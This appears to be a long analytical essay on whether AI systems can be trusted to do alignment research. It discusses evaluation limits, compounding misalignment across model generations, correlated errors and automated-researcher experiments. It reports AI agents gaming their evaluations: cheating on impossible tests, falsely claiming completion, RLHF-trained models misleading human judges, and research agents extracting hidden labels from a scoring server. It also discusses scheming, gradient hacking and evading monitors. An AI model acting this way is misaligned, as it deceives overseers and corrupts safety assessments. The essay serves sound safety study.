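In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth says he thinks a developer that hands alignment research to an AI won't know what to ask for, what is possible, or whether it has received what it asked for. He compares the developer to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

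Wentworth gives the example of a boss who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools finds that the model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and decides to trust the answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but it isn't a reason to believe the answer, because the predicted text has no particular connection to whether the plan will work. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

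He compares training an AI to hiring. Someone with no taste can't pick a good designer from a portfolio, and raters who don't understand alignment likewise can't reliably reward expert work on it. The person hiring also doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong, which rules out the usual remedy of trying something, seeing what fails and fixing it.

One reply is that people often buy expertise they lack, and most of them don't end up with nonsense. A reader's review posted below the essay makes a version of this reply. The reviewer argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it and, like Leike, that people otherwise couldn't adopt good human proposals either. But this defence holds only if the developer moves one step at a time, spends a long time thinking about the AI's proposals, and has strong protection against superhuman deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

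Ordinary clients can also rely on experts they don't understand because they can see the results and get a second opinion. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofing will find out whether the roof leaks when it rains, and can ask a second roofer, who will probably agree with the first about what counts as a leak. Alignment researchers can rely less on either check. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* cites the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how suddenly AI would take off, in which both made reasonable points and onlookers were left confused about who was right. A reviewer of AI-written arguments on such questions would be in much the same position. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says that OpenAI's claim might be true, but that alignment research is difficult to evaluate at present.

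Wentworth advises the client to become more of an expert. Even partial expertise helps somewhat, so he thinks developers should work on it even though nobody is likely to have a good understanding of how to align superhuman systems before they exist. Better interfaces would help too, he says, just as a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever stopped pilots from confusing it with the lever next to it. But the designer has to know which mistakes people will make. If Wentworth is right, the whole plan can go only as fast as people learn, however fast the AI writes.

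Philosophical questions may be the hardest to check. In the thread on Leike's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the philosophical side of alignment, asked whether OpenAI's approach would require automating philosophy. Dai's examples of relevant questions include what it means to help a user whose values are confused, and when an AI should refuse a request. In Dai's view, people readily accept bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress over the long run. Dai worried that AI could make people more likely to accept bad ideas and could disrupt that progress.

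Leike conceded that he was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research. He was "not sure" that judging philosophy is "always easier than generation", and said it is easy to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is persuasive and very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require answering many new philosophical questions, and thought some of them could wait.

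Dai answered that a short list could still be a big problem. Dai suggested training AI simultaneously on every kind of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that developers would learn early which kinds were lagging. This would reveal a system that was plainly bad at philosophy, but it would help less with Dai's other concern, that automated philosophy might seem to be going well when it wasn't.

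### Fuzzy judgements inside ordinary experiments

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to think that research outside philosophy is also hard to judge. They set scheming and sabotage aside and look at undetected errors. If they are right, a developer could not solve the problem by leaving philosophy to people and automating the rest.

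A fuzzy task, one without a clear test of success, can still be easy to check. People agree about which photographs show a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can make up for reviewers' independent mistakes by adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote, but this doesn't help if they all lean the same way.

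Alignment research has a lot of these tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they want to know. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs a benchmark and sees whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but can't safely give it the chance. So the researcher measures a stand-in, such as the model's answers to an honesty test or the behaviour of a smaller model trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the stand-in reveals about what the original model would do.

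Work that looks crisp can be full of such judgements. An agent searching a new model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation, how to read an ambiguous response and what to report. A reviewer could confirm that the code runs and the calculations are correct, and still miss that the agent looked in the wrong places. Carlsmith's proposal to automate empirical research first and conceptual research later is harder to follow because the experiments themselves involve conceptual judgements.

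Human researchers make bad judgements too. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous ether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Science often recovers from mistakes like this because later experiments contradict them. In alignment, an optimistic safety assessment might be contradicted only when a dangerous system is released.

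This argument is strong for the final judgement but applies less to the many smaller results along the way. Researchers can safely test a method on weak models, find that it fails and try again. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They doubt that methods that work on these models will keep working beyond human level.

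### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Reviewers have some experience of the mistakes human researchers make, but an AI may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a human reviewer probably wouldn't look for it. This leak would be simple to fix once someone noticed it, but others could be subtler, because models can pick up clues about who wrote a text that people would never think to check.

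Later systems may also produce arguments that people can't follow at all because they use concepts no human has learned. Under Leike's rule, reviewers would discard these arguments. A developer might not do so if the argument came from a system with an excellent record and a competitor was close behind.

Today's models make plenty of errors, though usually not hidden ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on programming tasks with no solution, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These errors are easy to catch because the testers know the task is impossible. Developers should worry about how training against the errors reviewers catch affects a model, because it may teach the model to stop making errors or only to stop making the ones that get caught.

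*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the second effect in small models. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems, using rewards that imitated human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, they approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

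The reading model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Nobody had designed the training to produce deception. The researchers also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance here, so a method that reliably detects planted sabotage could still miss deception that nobody intended.

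The study has clear limits. The models were tiny by later standards, and a researcher reviewing a safety paper would have more than ten minutes. For programming, the team rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because its judges tended to write simple tests. It did not use a record of what judges had approved. The study shows that the effect can happen under fairly ordinary training, but not how large it would be with expert reviewers and the best models.

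As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of every 100 drafts from a research system contain a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of the flawed drafts without rejecting any sound ones. They would reject 18 drafts and accept 82. Two of the accepted drafts, or 2.4%, would be flawed.

Now suppose that training for approval leaves the number of flawed drafts unchanged, but the flaws that remain are ones reviewers catch only 30% of the time. They reject six drafts and accept 94, of which 14 are flawed, or 14.9%. In general, if a fraction *f* of drafts are flawed and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of those, the flawed share of accepted work is

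*f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*).

The developer can't see the 14 flawed papers that passed review. It sees that rejections have fallen from 18 to six, and may reasonably conclude that the system has improved. Even a real improvement might not be enough. With reviewers who catch only 30% of flaws, the system would have to cut its share of flawed drafts from 20% to about 3.4% to return the share of flawed papers among those accepted to its earlier level.

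A catch rate of 30% is plausible. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. If anything, 90% is optimistic. With the rates from Wen and colleagues' reading task, the flawed share of accepted work rises less, from 9.3% to 14.0%, mostly because the reviewing was poor to start with.

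AI critics could bring the figure back down. Together, the tools Litvak tested caught 93% of errors, which in the invented example would leave 1.7% of accepted work flawed. But those errors didn't come from a system trained to get past the tools. If a developer uses its critics to train the research system, the training will push the system to produce work that satisfies the critics too. It would be safer to keep some critics out of training and use them only to measure how much the others miss.

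### Too much to read

Reviewers also have to keep up with the amount of research AI produces. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira describe giving commercial AI agents a broad topic and telling them to make progress and not stop. On subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, mostly in optimisation theory, within a few weeks. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the two researchers could read in a week.

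Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take them months. Even two months of one person's working hours would be about seven hours per potential paper, compared with the one hour in Stephen McAleese's example. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Alignment researchers could use computer verification only for the formal part of their work.

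Bowkis and colleagues expect this sort of volume to pressure reviewers to hurry, which would lower the catch rate further. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to check. The developer would score the agent on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those results. Reviewers would have less to read, but the first agent could score perfectly by faithfully condensing wrong conclusions.

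### Two remedies and their limits

If human approval is a poor guide on some tasks, a developer could train the AI on related tasks that people can mark and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call this remedy generalisation. In their example, a developer trains an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asks it to design a new experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. The training teaches the AI how models behave in the existing tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI may have learned nothing useful about it. To find out whether the skill has carried over, somebody has to judge the new experiment, which people couldn't do in the first place.

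Some people expect the skills models learn from enough checkable tasks to carry over to all other tasks. Models already write well, even though writing has no clear right answers, which offers some support for this view. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly. Models' writing ability is therefore weak evidence that skills will carry over to tasks on which human feedback is unreliable. A good theory of when skills carry over would help, but no one has developed one yet.

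Despite his optimism, Leike didn't want to depend on generalisation. In his 2022 essay he wrote that a developer that relies on it instead of evaluating what its systems do is "flying blind", and may not find out until far too late that generalisation has stopped working. He wanted people to be able to evaluate everything with the help of AI assistants, and to evaluate the assistants' work in turn. His case therefore depends on scalable oversight, the other remedy.

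Most methods of scalable oversight break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to settle only the one point on which the argument turns. Bowkis and colleagues object that the smaller questions may be fuzzy as well. One of them might be how far an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model bears on whether the successor is scheming. Experts could disagree about that for years, whereas the existing methods assume that one person can answer it correctly. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how often that is true in alignment research. (Putting the answers back together is a further problem, because the errors in them may be correlated.)

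They also propose ways to test this, similar to the tests Carlsmith suggested. Researchers could measure how much a method helps non-experts answer questions that otherwise only experts could answer. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Experiments like these could replace the 90% and 30% in the example with measured rates.

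Carlsmith took some comfort from the commercial pressure to solve such problems, but it may come too late. He warned that by the time AI transforms the rest of science, rapid AI progress may already have used up much of the time for alignment research.

All of these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer. They can measure how well outsiders judge experts, but the plan eventually requires people to judge systems that are better at the work than any expert. Leike has since told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. A method that does well in the tests would still have to work on questions whose answers nobody can check, so scalable oversight relies at least partly on generalisation.

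## How errors pass from one model generation to the next

The plan spans many generations of AI systems. Once a developer judges a system safe, that system helps judge the next one, so its mistakes can carry over to its successors.

### The Agent N chain

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* models the plan as a chain that starts with Agent 0. Copies of Agent N work with people on how to align Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which in this model is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps produce the assessment of Agent N+2. The hope is that if each agent is only a little more capable than the last, Agent N can always do the extra research that Agent N+1 requires.

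At each link in the chain, Agent N must not be scheming, or it may sabotage the research. Agent N and its human colleagues must find a way to align Agent N+1. Their assessment of its safety must also be calibrated, meaning that if they give many systems a 99% chance of being safe, about 99% of those systems are.

Bowkis and colleagues add another condition in a footnote. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether others can judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. A perfectly loyal agent could fail this condition if nobody else can follow its arguments. Small steps in capability don't obviously help, because the human reviewers' abilities stay roughly the same and the gap between them and the agents grows with each step.

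Small risks of error add up over successive assessments. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten assessments has a 0.95 probability of being right, provided the earlier ones were right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Raising that chance to 95% would require each assessment to be right about 99.5% of the time. Taking five larger steps at the original reliability would raise the chance to 0.77, but each assessment would have to cover a bigger jump in capability, so it would probably be less reliable.

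This calculation treats every wrong assessment as final. In practice, a slightly flawed agent might help people find and remove its flaw, or it might build a successor that is worse. A second illustrative model allows for both. Let *e*(*n*) measure how far Agent *n* falls short of full alignment, and suppose that

*e*(*n*+1) = *a* × *e*(*n*) + *b*.

Suppose each model's misalignment is *a* times its predecessor's, plus a new amount *b*. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, misalignment settles at *b*/(1 − *a*) = 0.02, wherever it started. If *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0, it grows about sixfold in ten generations. Keeping *a* below 1 isn't enough by itself, because with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.01, misalignment settles at 0.2, which may be far too high. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, but much of the dispute about the chain of models amounts to disagreement over whether *a* is below or above 1.

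### The case that flaws shrink

Christiano gave the best-known argument for a value below 1 in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He reasoned that agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like that approximation to improve.

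Suppose Agent 3 has learned to care slightly too much about finishing quickly. If it is corrigible and someone points this out, it will help keep the flaw out of Agent 4, but if it isn't corrigible, it has a reason to pass the preference on.

Christiano concluded that developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility. He described it as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to it. On this view, small errors do little harm as a line of AI systems design their successors. He thought developers could get close enough because an agent needs no detailed model of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them, and a smarter agent should predict this better.

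The argument doesn't cover every agent that cooperates. Christiano warned that if an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals and thinks cooperation serves them, a slight difference in goals would turn the two into adversaries. So *a* might be well below 1 for one agent and above 1 for another, even if the two behave identically until they disagree with their overseers. He also granted that some small changes would still make an agent stop being corrigible, and that corrigibility learned in training doesn't adequately protect against failures of the training itself.

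*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, presents a newer version of the argument that requires more of the first agents. Besides being corrigible, they must be wise and competent enough to improve their successors' judgement. Redwood calls the set of agents that can do this the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but admits that reaching it may be very hard. It guesses that, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over competitors, the agents would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This estimate leaves out most of what critics doubt, because it assumes the good start, and the essay treats scheming as a separate problem.

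Keeping a system in the basin may also take a lot of research. Redwood compares this work with the research needed to make the system that capable. It might be negligible by comparison or ten times as much, and a developer in a close race might not do it.

Joshua Clymer described a chain of AIs that build their successors in the discussion of his essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). A developer first builds an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of that AI then build and check a simulation of the same researcher working for six months, and the period keeps doubling until it reaches 32 years after seven doublings. Each simulation has to handle only a small change from what it has done before.

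Clymer himself raised the objection that "surely the errors compound". He answered that they might if nobody watched for them, but that a faithful simulation of a careful researcher would. He suggested that the simulations could create a varied population whose members fail in slightly different ways, so that they notice and repair one another's faults. He said he didn't know whether this would work.

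One critic compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that humans couldn't control the final agents, if control means leaving the agents no way to do harm. He argued that trust would pass along the chain instead. If so, a single agent that wrongly vouches for its successor can break the chain, and the humans may be unable to notice. Another critic objected that combining safe parts doesn't, in general, produce a safe whole.

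### The case that flaws grow

Flaws can compound without any agent intending it. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* gives the example of a developer who uses one model to clean the next model's training data by removing texts it judges "factually implausible". If the model has a small bias against some group of people, it will tend to keep hostile texts about them and discard favourable ones. The next model then learns from more biased data than the first. Bowkis and colleagues point out that something similar could happen in research. Once agents invent the measures of alignment that other agents try to improve, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the work that relies on it. Anthropic has itself said that misalignment could compound.

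A corrigible agent might correct such flaws if someone recognised them as flaws. Yudkowsky doubted this in the discussion with Clymer. He imagined Open Philanthropy in 2020 wanting an AI to say honestly whether the funder's forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2050 was groundless. In his example, Open Philanthropy can train the AI only on its own material, and its judges always reward people who say the risk is even smaller than the funder thinks. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would learn to contradict those judges. Even an agent willing to accept correction won't report an error that it shares with its overseers, so *a* is at least 1 for such errors.

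Jeremy Gillen replied to Christiano in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder uses the lake trials to find and fix leaks and drag. After that, the builder can learn little more from them, although a storm will strain the hull in ways no lake can. A good builder estimates those strains from theory and tests each component against them.

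Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm is having run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. When developers see bad behaviour in testing, the easiest fix is to train against examples of it, which may only teach the model to pass the test.

If Gillen is right, no single value of *a* describes the chain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Agent 0 has visible flaws of 0.09 and hidden flaws of 0.01. In each generation, the visible flaws halve and the hidden ones grow by a fifth. Total misalignment falls from 0.10 to about 0.026 by Agent 4, then climbs to 0.062 by Agent 10. The visible flaws, the only ones the developer can measure, shrink about a thousandfold over the ten generations.

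An honest agent could help by reporting flaws it notices in itself. Gillen expects it to find some, but thinks that for the most important changes ahead, it would be guessing about its future behaviour much as the researchers are. Current models have trouble even with simpler errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in text from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Making the models produce a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not used it. This is mildly encouraging, though noticing a calculation error is very different from noticing a flaw in one's own goals.

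Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this on imagining flaws that would pass every available test and cause trouble later, a method he admits can produce extremely implausible examples. His argument that the available tests can't catch every flaw is stronger than his estimate of the remaining danger.

A line of perfectly corrigible agents might still go wrong if its human overseers do. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai pointed out that powerful AI may expose people to experiences and persuasive messages that distort their values. Christiano's argument therefore seems to need a second basin of attraction, around the overseers' true values, so that people who start with distorted values end up with correct ones. But if that basin existed, developers could aim for human values directly, and the case for corrigibility in particular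 would be weaker.

Carlsmith is less worried about small flaws. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions in safe ways. He thinks such systems have much more "error tolerance" than ones that pursue long-term goals of their own as hard as they can, especially at the intermediate capability that alignment research requires. If he is right, *e* can be larger before it becomes dangerous, which gives developers more time but doesn't stop *e* from growing.

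### Why more evidence may not help

For each new model, the developer has to combine many inconclusive results. Suppose Agent N+1 has a 50% chance of being misaligned and takes five tests. An aligned system would pass them all, while a misaligned one would pass each test 20% of the time. If those passes are independent, a misaligned system passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, so five passes reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 3,000.

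Now suppose half of that 20% comes from one blind spot shared by all five tests. One misaligned system in ten then has a flaw that every test misses, so it passes all five, while the other nine hardly ever do. A misaligned system therefore passes all five tests with probability just over 0.1, and the chance that a system that has passed them is misaligned is about 0.1/1.1, or 1 in 11, even though each test is as good as before. Adding a hundred tests with the same blind spot would still leave that chance at about 1 in 11, whereas adding one equally good test without it would reduce the chance to about 1 in 51.

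If a shared blind spot accounts for even one percentage point of the 20 percent miss rate, the chance that an error survives five passes is about 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 3,000.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, none of the papers is good evidence, though each may be otherwise correct.

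Some overlaps are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique. Others are harder, because three results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Tossing two fair coins, for example, produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. Overlaps can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

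Safety engineers can use a Bayesian belief network to map how the probability of each claim depends on the others, but the network can include only the dependencies that its makers suspect. A developer could instead have an agent pick out a few decisive papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Existing scalable oversight methods don't solve the problem either. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into deductive steps, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

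### Copies, different models and people

Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots when they do research. They have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), were trained on the same data, and picked up the same biases from the reward model that scored them. If Agent N lacks knowledge of a certain way of hiding a backdoor, a thousand copies won't check for it, so their thousand reports of finding nothing provide little more evidence than one report would.

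Using different models, the most obvious remedy, helps less than one might hope. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. They tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. In one set of results, averaging across the 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced independent errors nearly fourfold.

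Larger models show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *k* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is as good as that of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. By this formula the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of such models would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd of them is worth up to five.

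The overlap may be getting worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models made more similar mistakes in its tests, even after correcting for chance agreement. Switching to another architecture may not be enough to restore variety. It is also unclear how much using another company's models would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among models from the same developer, but the study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

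These studies used questions with known answers, so it is uncertain how far they apply to alignment research. Varied models are also more useful for finding errors than for averaging opinions, because an error is found if any one of them catches it. Together, the review tools Litvak tested caught more planted errors than the best one did alone, though adding more tools of the same kind wouldn't have caught the omissions they all missed. A developer might also use an earlier model to judge a later one, but this adds variety only to the extent that the two were trained differently.

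Independent replication can help if the second team would fail for different reasons. Having another copy of Agent N rerun the same code can catch mistakes in running the experiment, but will probably leave the assumptions behind it untested. A team that starts from a rival theory and designs its own test is more likely to expose a shared mistake. That team has to redo most of the research, so developers could probably do this for only a few of the results behind each assessment.

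Human reviewers are the least like the agents, although they share some biases with them. According to *Automation collapse*, developers who validate automated alignment research by empirical testing will still need people to do safety assurance work similar to what alignment methods written by people would need. Automation would then speed up finding methods much more than establishing that they are safe.

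It is unclear how well people would do this. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and see whether they notice. The proposal's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might. In the earlier example of ten assessments, each wrong 5% of the time, suppose people caught half of the errors and the developer stopped to correct them. The chance of getting through all ten without an uncorrected error would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. For a 0.95 chance, people would have to catch nine in ten errors.

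## What experiments with AI alignment researchers have found

In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic ran two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with very little human help. In both, the agents got an automatic score for how well each idea had worked, so nobody had to judge every result by hand. A group led by Princeton University researchers gave agents research questions with no such score, and the agents did much worse.

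### Nine agents and a measurable problem

The first Anthropic experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI whose work people can't fully judge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a "teacher" with half a billion parameters and a "student" with four billion. Leike, who had proposed the minimal viable product for alignment, was a co-author. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labelled the training examples, some wrongly, and the student learned from those labels.

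The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

(*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's own accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after weak supervision, and *ceiling* is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If these were 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR would be 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

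Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own sandbox for experiments, and they shared their findings on a forum. Agents got scores by sending the student's answers to a server that held the correct ones. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

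The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people only tuned existing ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would also put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Still, a developer that can buy 800 hours of this work for $18,000 may not care much how productive each hour is.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. With these starting points, the agents reached just over four times the human score. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Copies of one model might be expected to converge like this. The researchers could prevent it with nine short prompts, probably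 because they already knew the main ways to approach the problem.

One of the odder methods, with a PGR of 0.75, used the student's internal representations of the training examples. It kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted those representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and discarded the rest. Wen and colleagues called the idea alien, but they could follow it. They said that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing the methods would have. This is some support for Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it, though they already knew from the score which methods were worth reading.

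### How far the 0.97 carries

The agents could ask the server for a score as often as they liked, so they could keep any method that happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues admit that this made the test set "a validation set", which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure how well the chosen one performs. Their trials on other tasks are better evidence of how well the methods work.

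In two of these trials, the models judged whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The researchers adjusted the settings of the agents' methods but didn't change the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double the human baseline. Another method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

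The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full study it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. The failed trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect they drew on Sonnet 4's preferences too crudely, by making it answer A or B without reasoning first. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. A single trial of one method isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

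The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which AI model had written each one and how reliable that model was. Some trained a model repeatedly with different random starting values and kept the version that happened to score highest. Others picked out the five answers they were least sure of, then extracted the correct labels from the server by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose.

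None of the researchers had predicted any of the agents' hacks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents kept hacking and used their submissions more carefully.

Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected and said they don't invalidate the result. But they would have been rewarded if judged by score alone. Although Anthropic chose the task for being unusually easy to score, someone still had to notice that a method that ignores the teacher can't be a way of learning from it, however well it scores. Testing on unfamiliar data didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, since some that worked on easy problems also worked on the harder ones in the test set.

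Wen and colleagues hope that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works everywhere, which developers could then use to train agents on fuzzy tasks, where people are the weak teachers. But calculating the PGR requires a set of correct answers, which fuzzy tasks don't have, so developers would have to trust that the method still worked on them. The best method so far carried over well to mathematics but only about half as well to code.

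### Ten known failures

The second experiment, in August 2026, was broader. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

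The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean, so a method couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third averages 40% in the ordinary way, but its geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

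| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has internally marked as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
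| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers protected the scoring much better than in April. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For every failure, the researchers also used a benchmark that they hadn't told the agents about, on data the agents couldn't access. Before a method ran, a separate Opus 4.8 monitor checked that its code didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent also had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its account afterwards.

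The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and on nearly every test with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and rates the responses. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave, not just their scores. The evidence is a little weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

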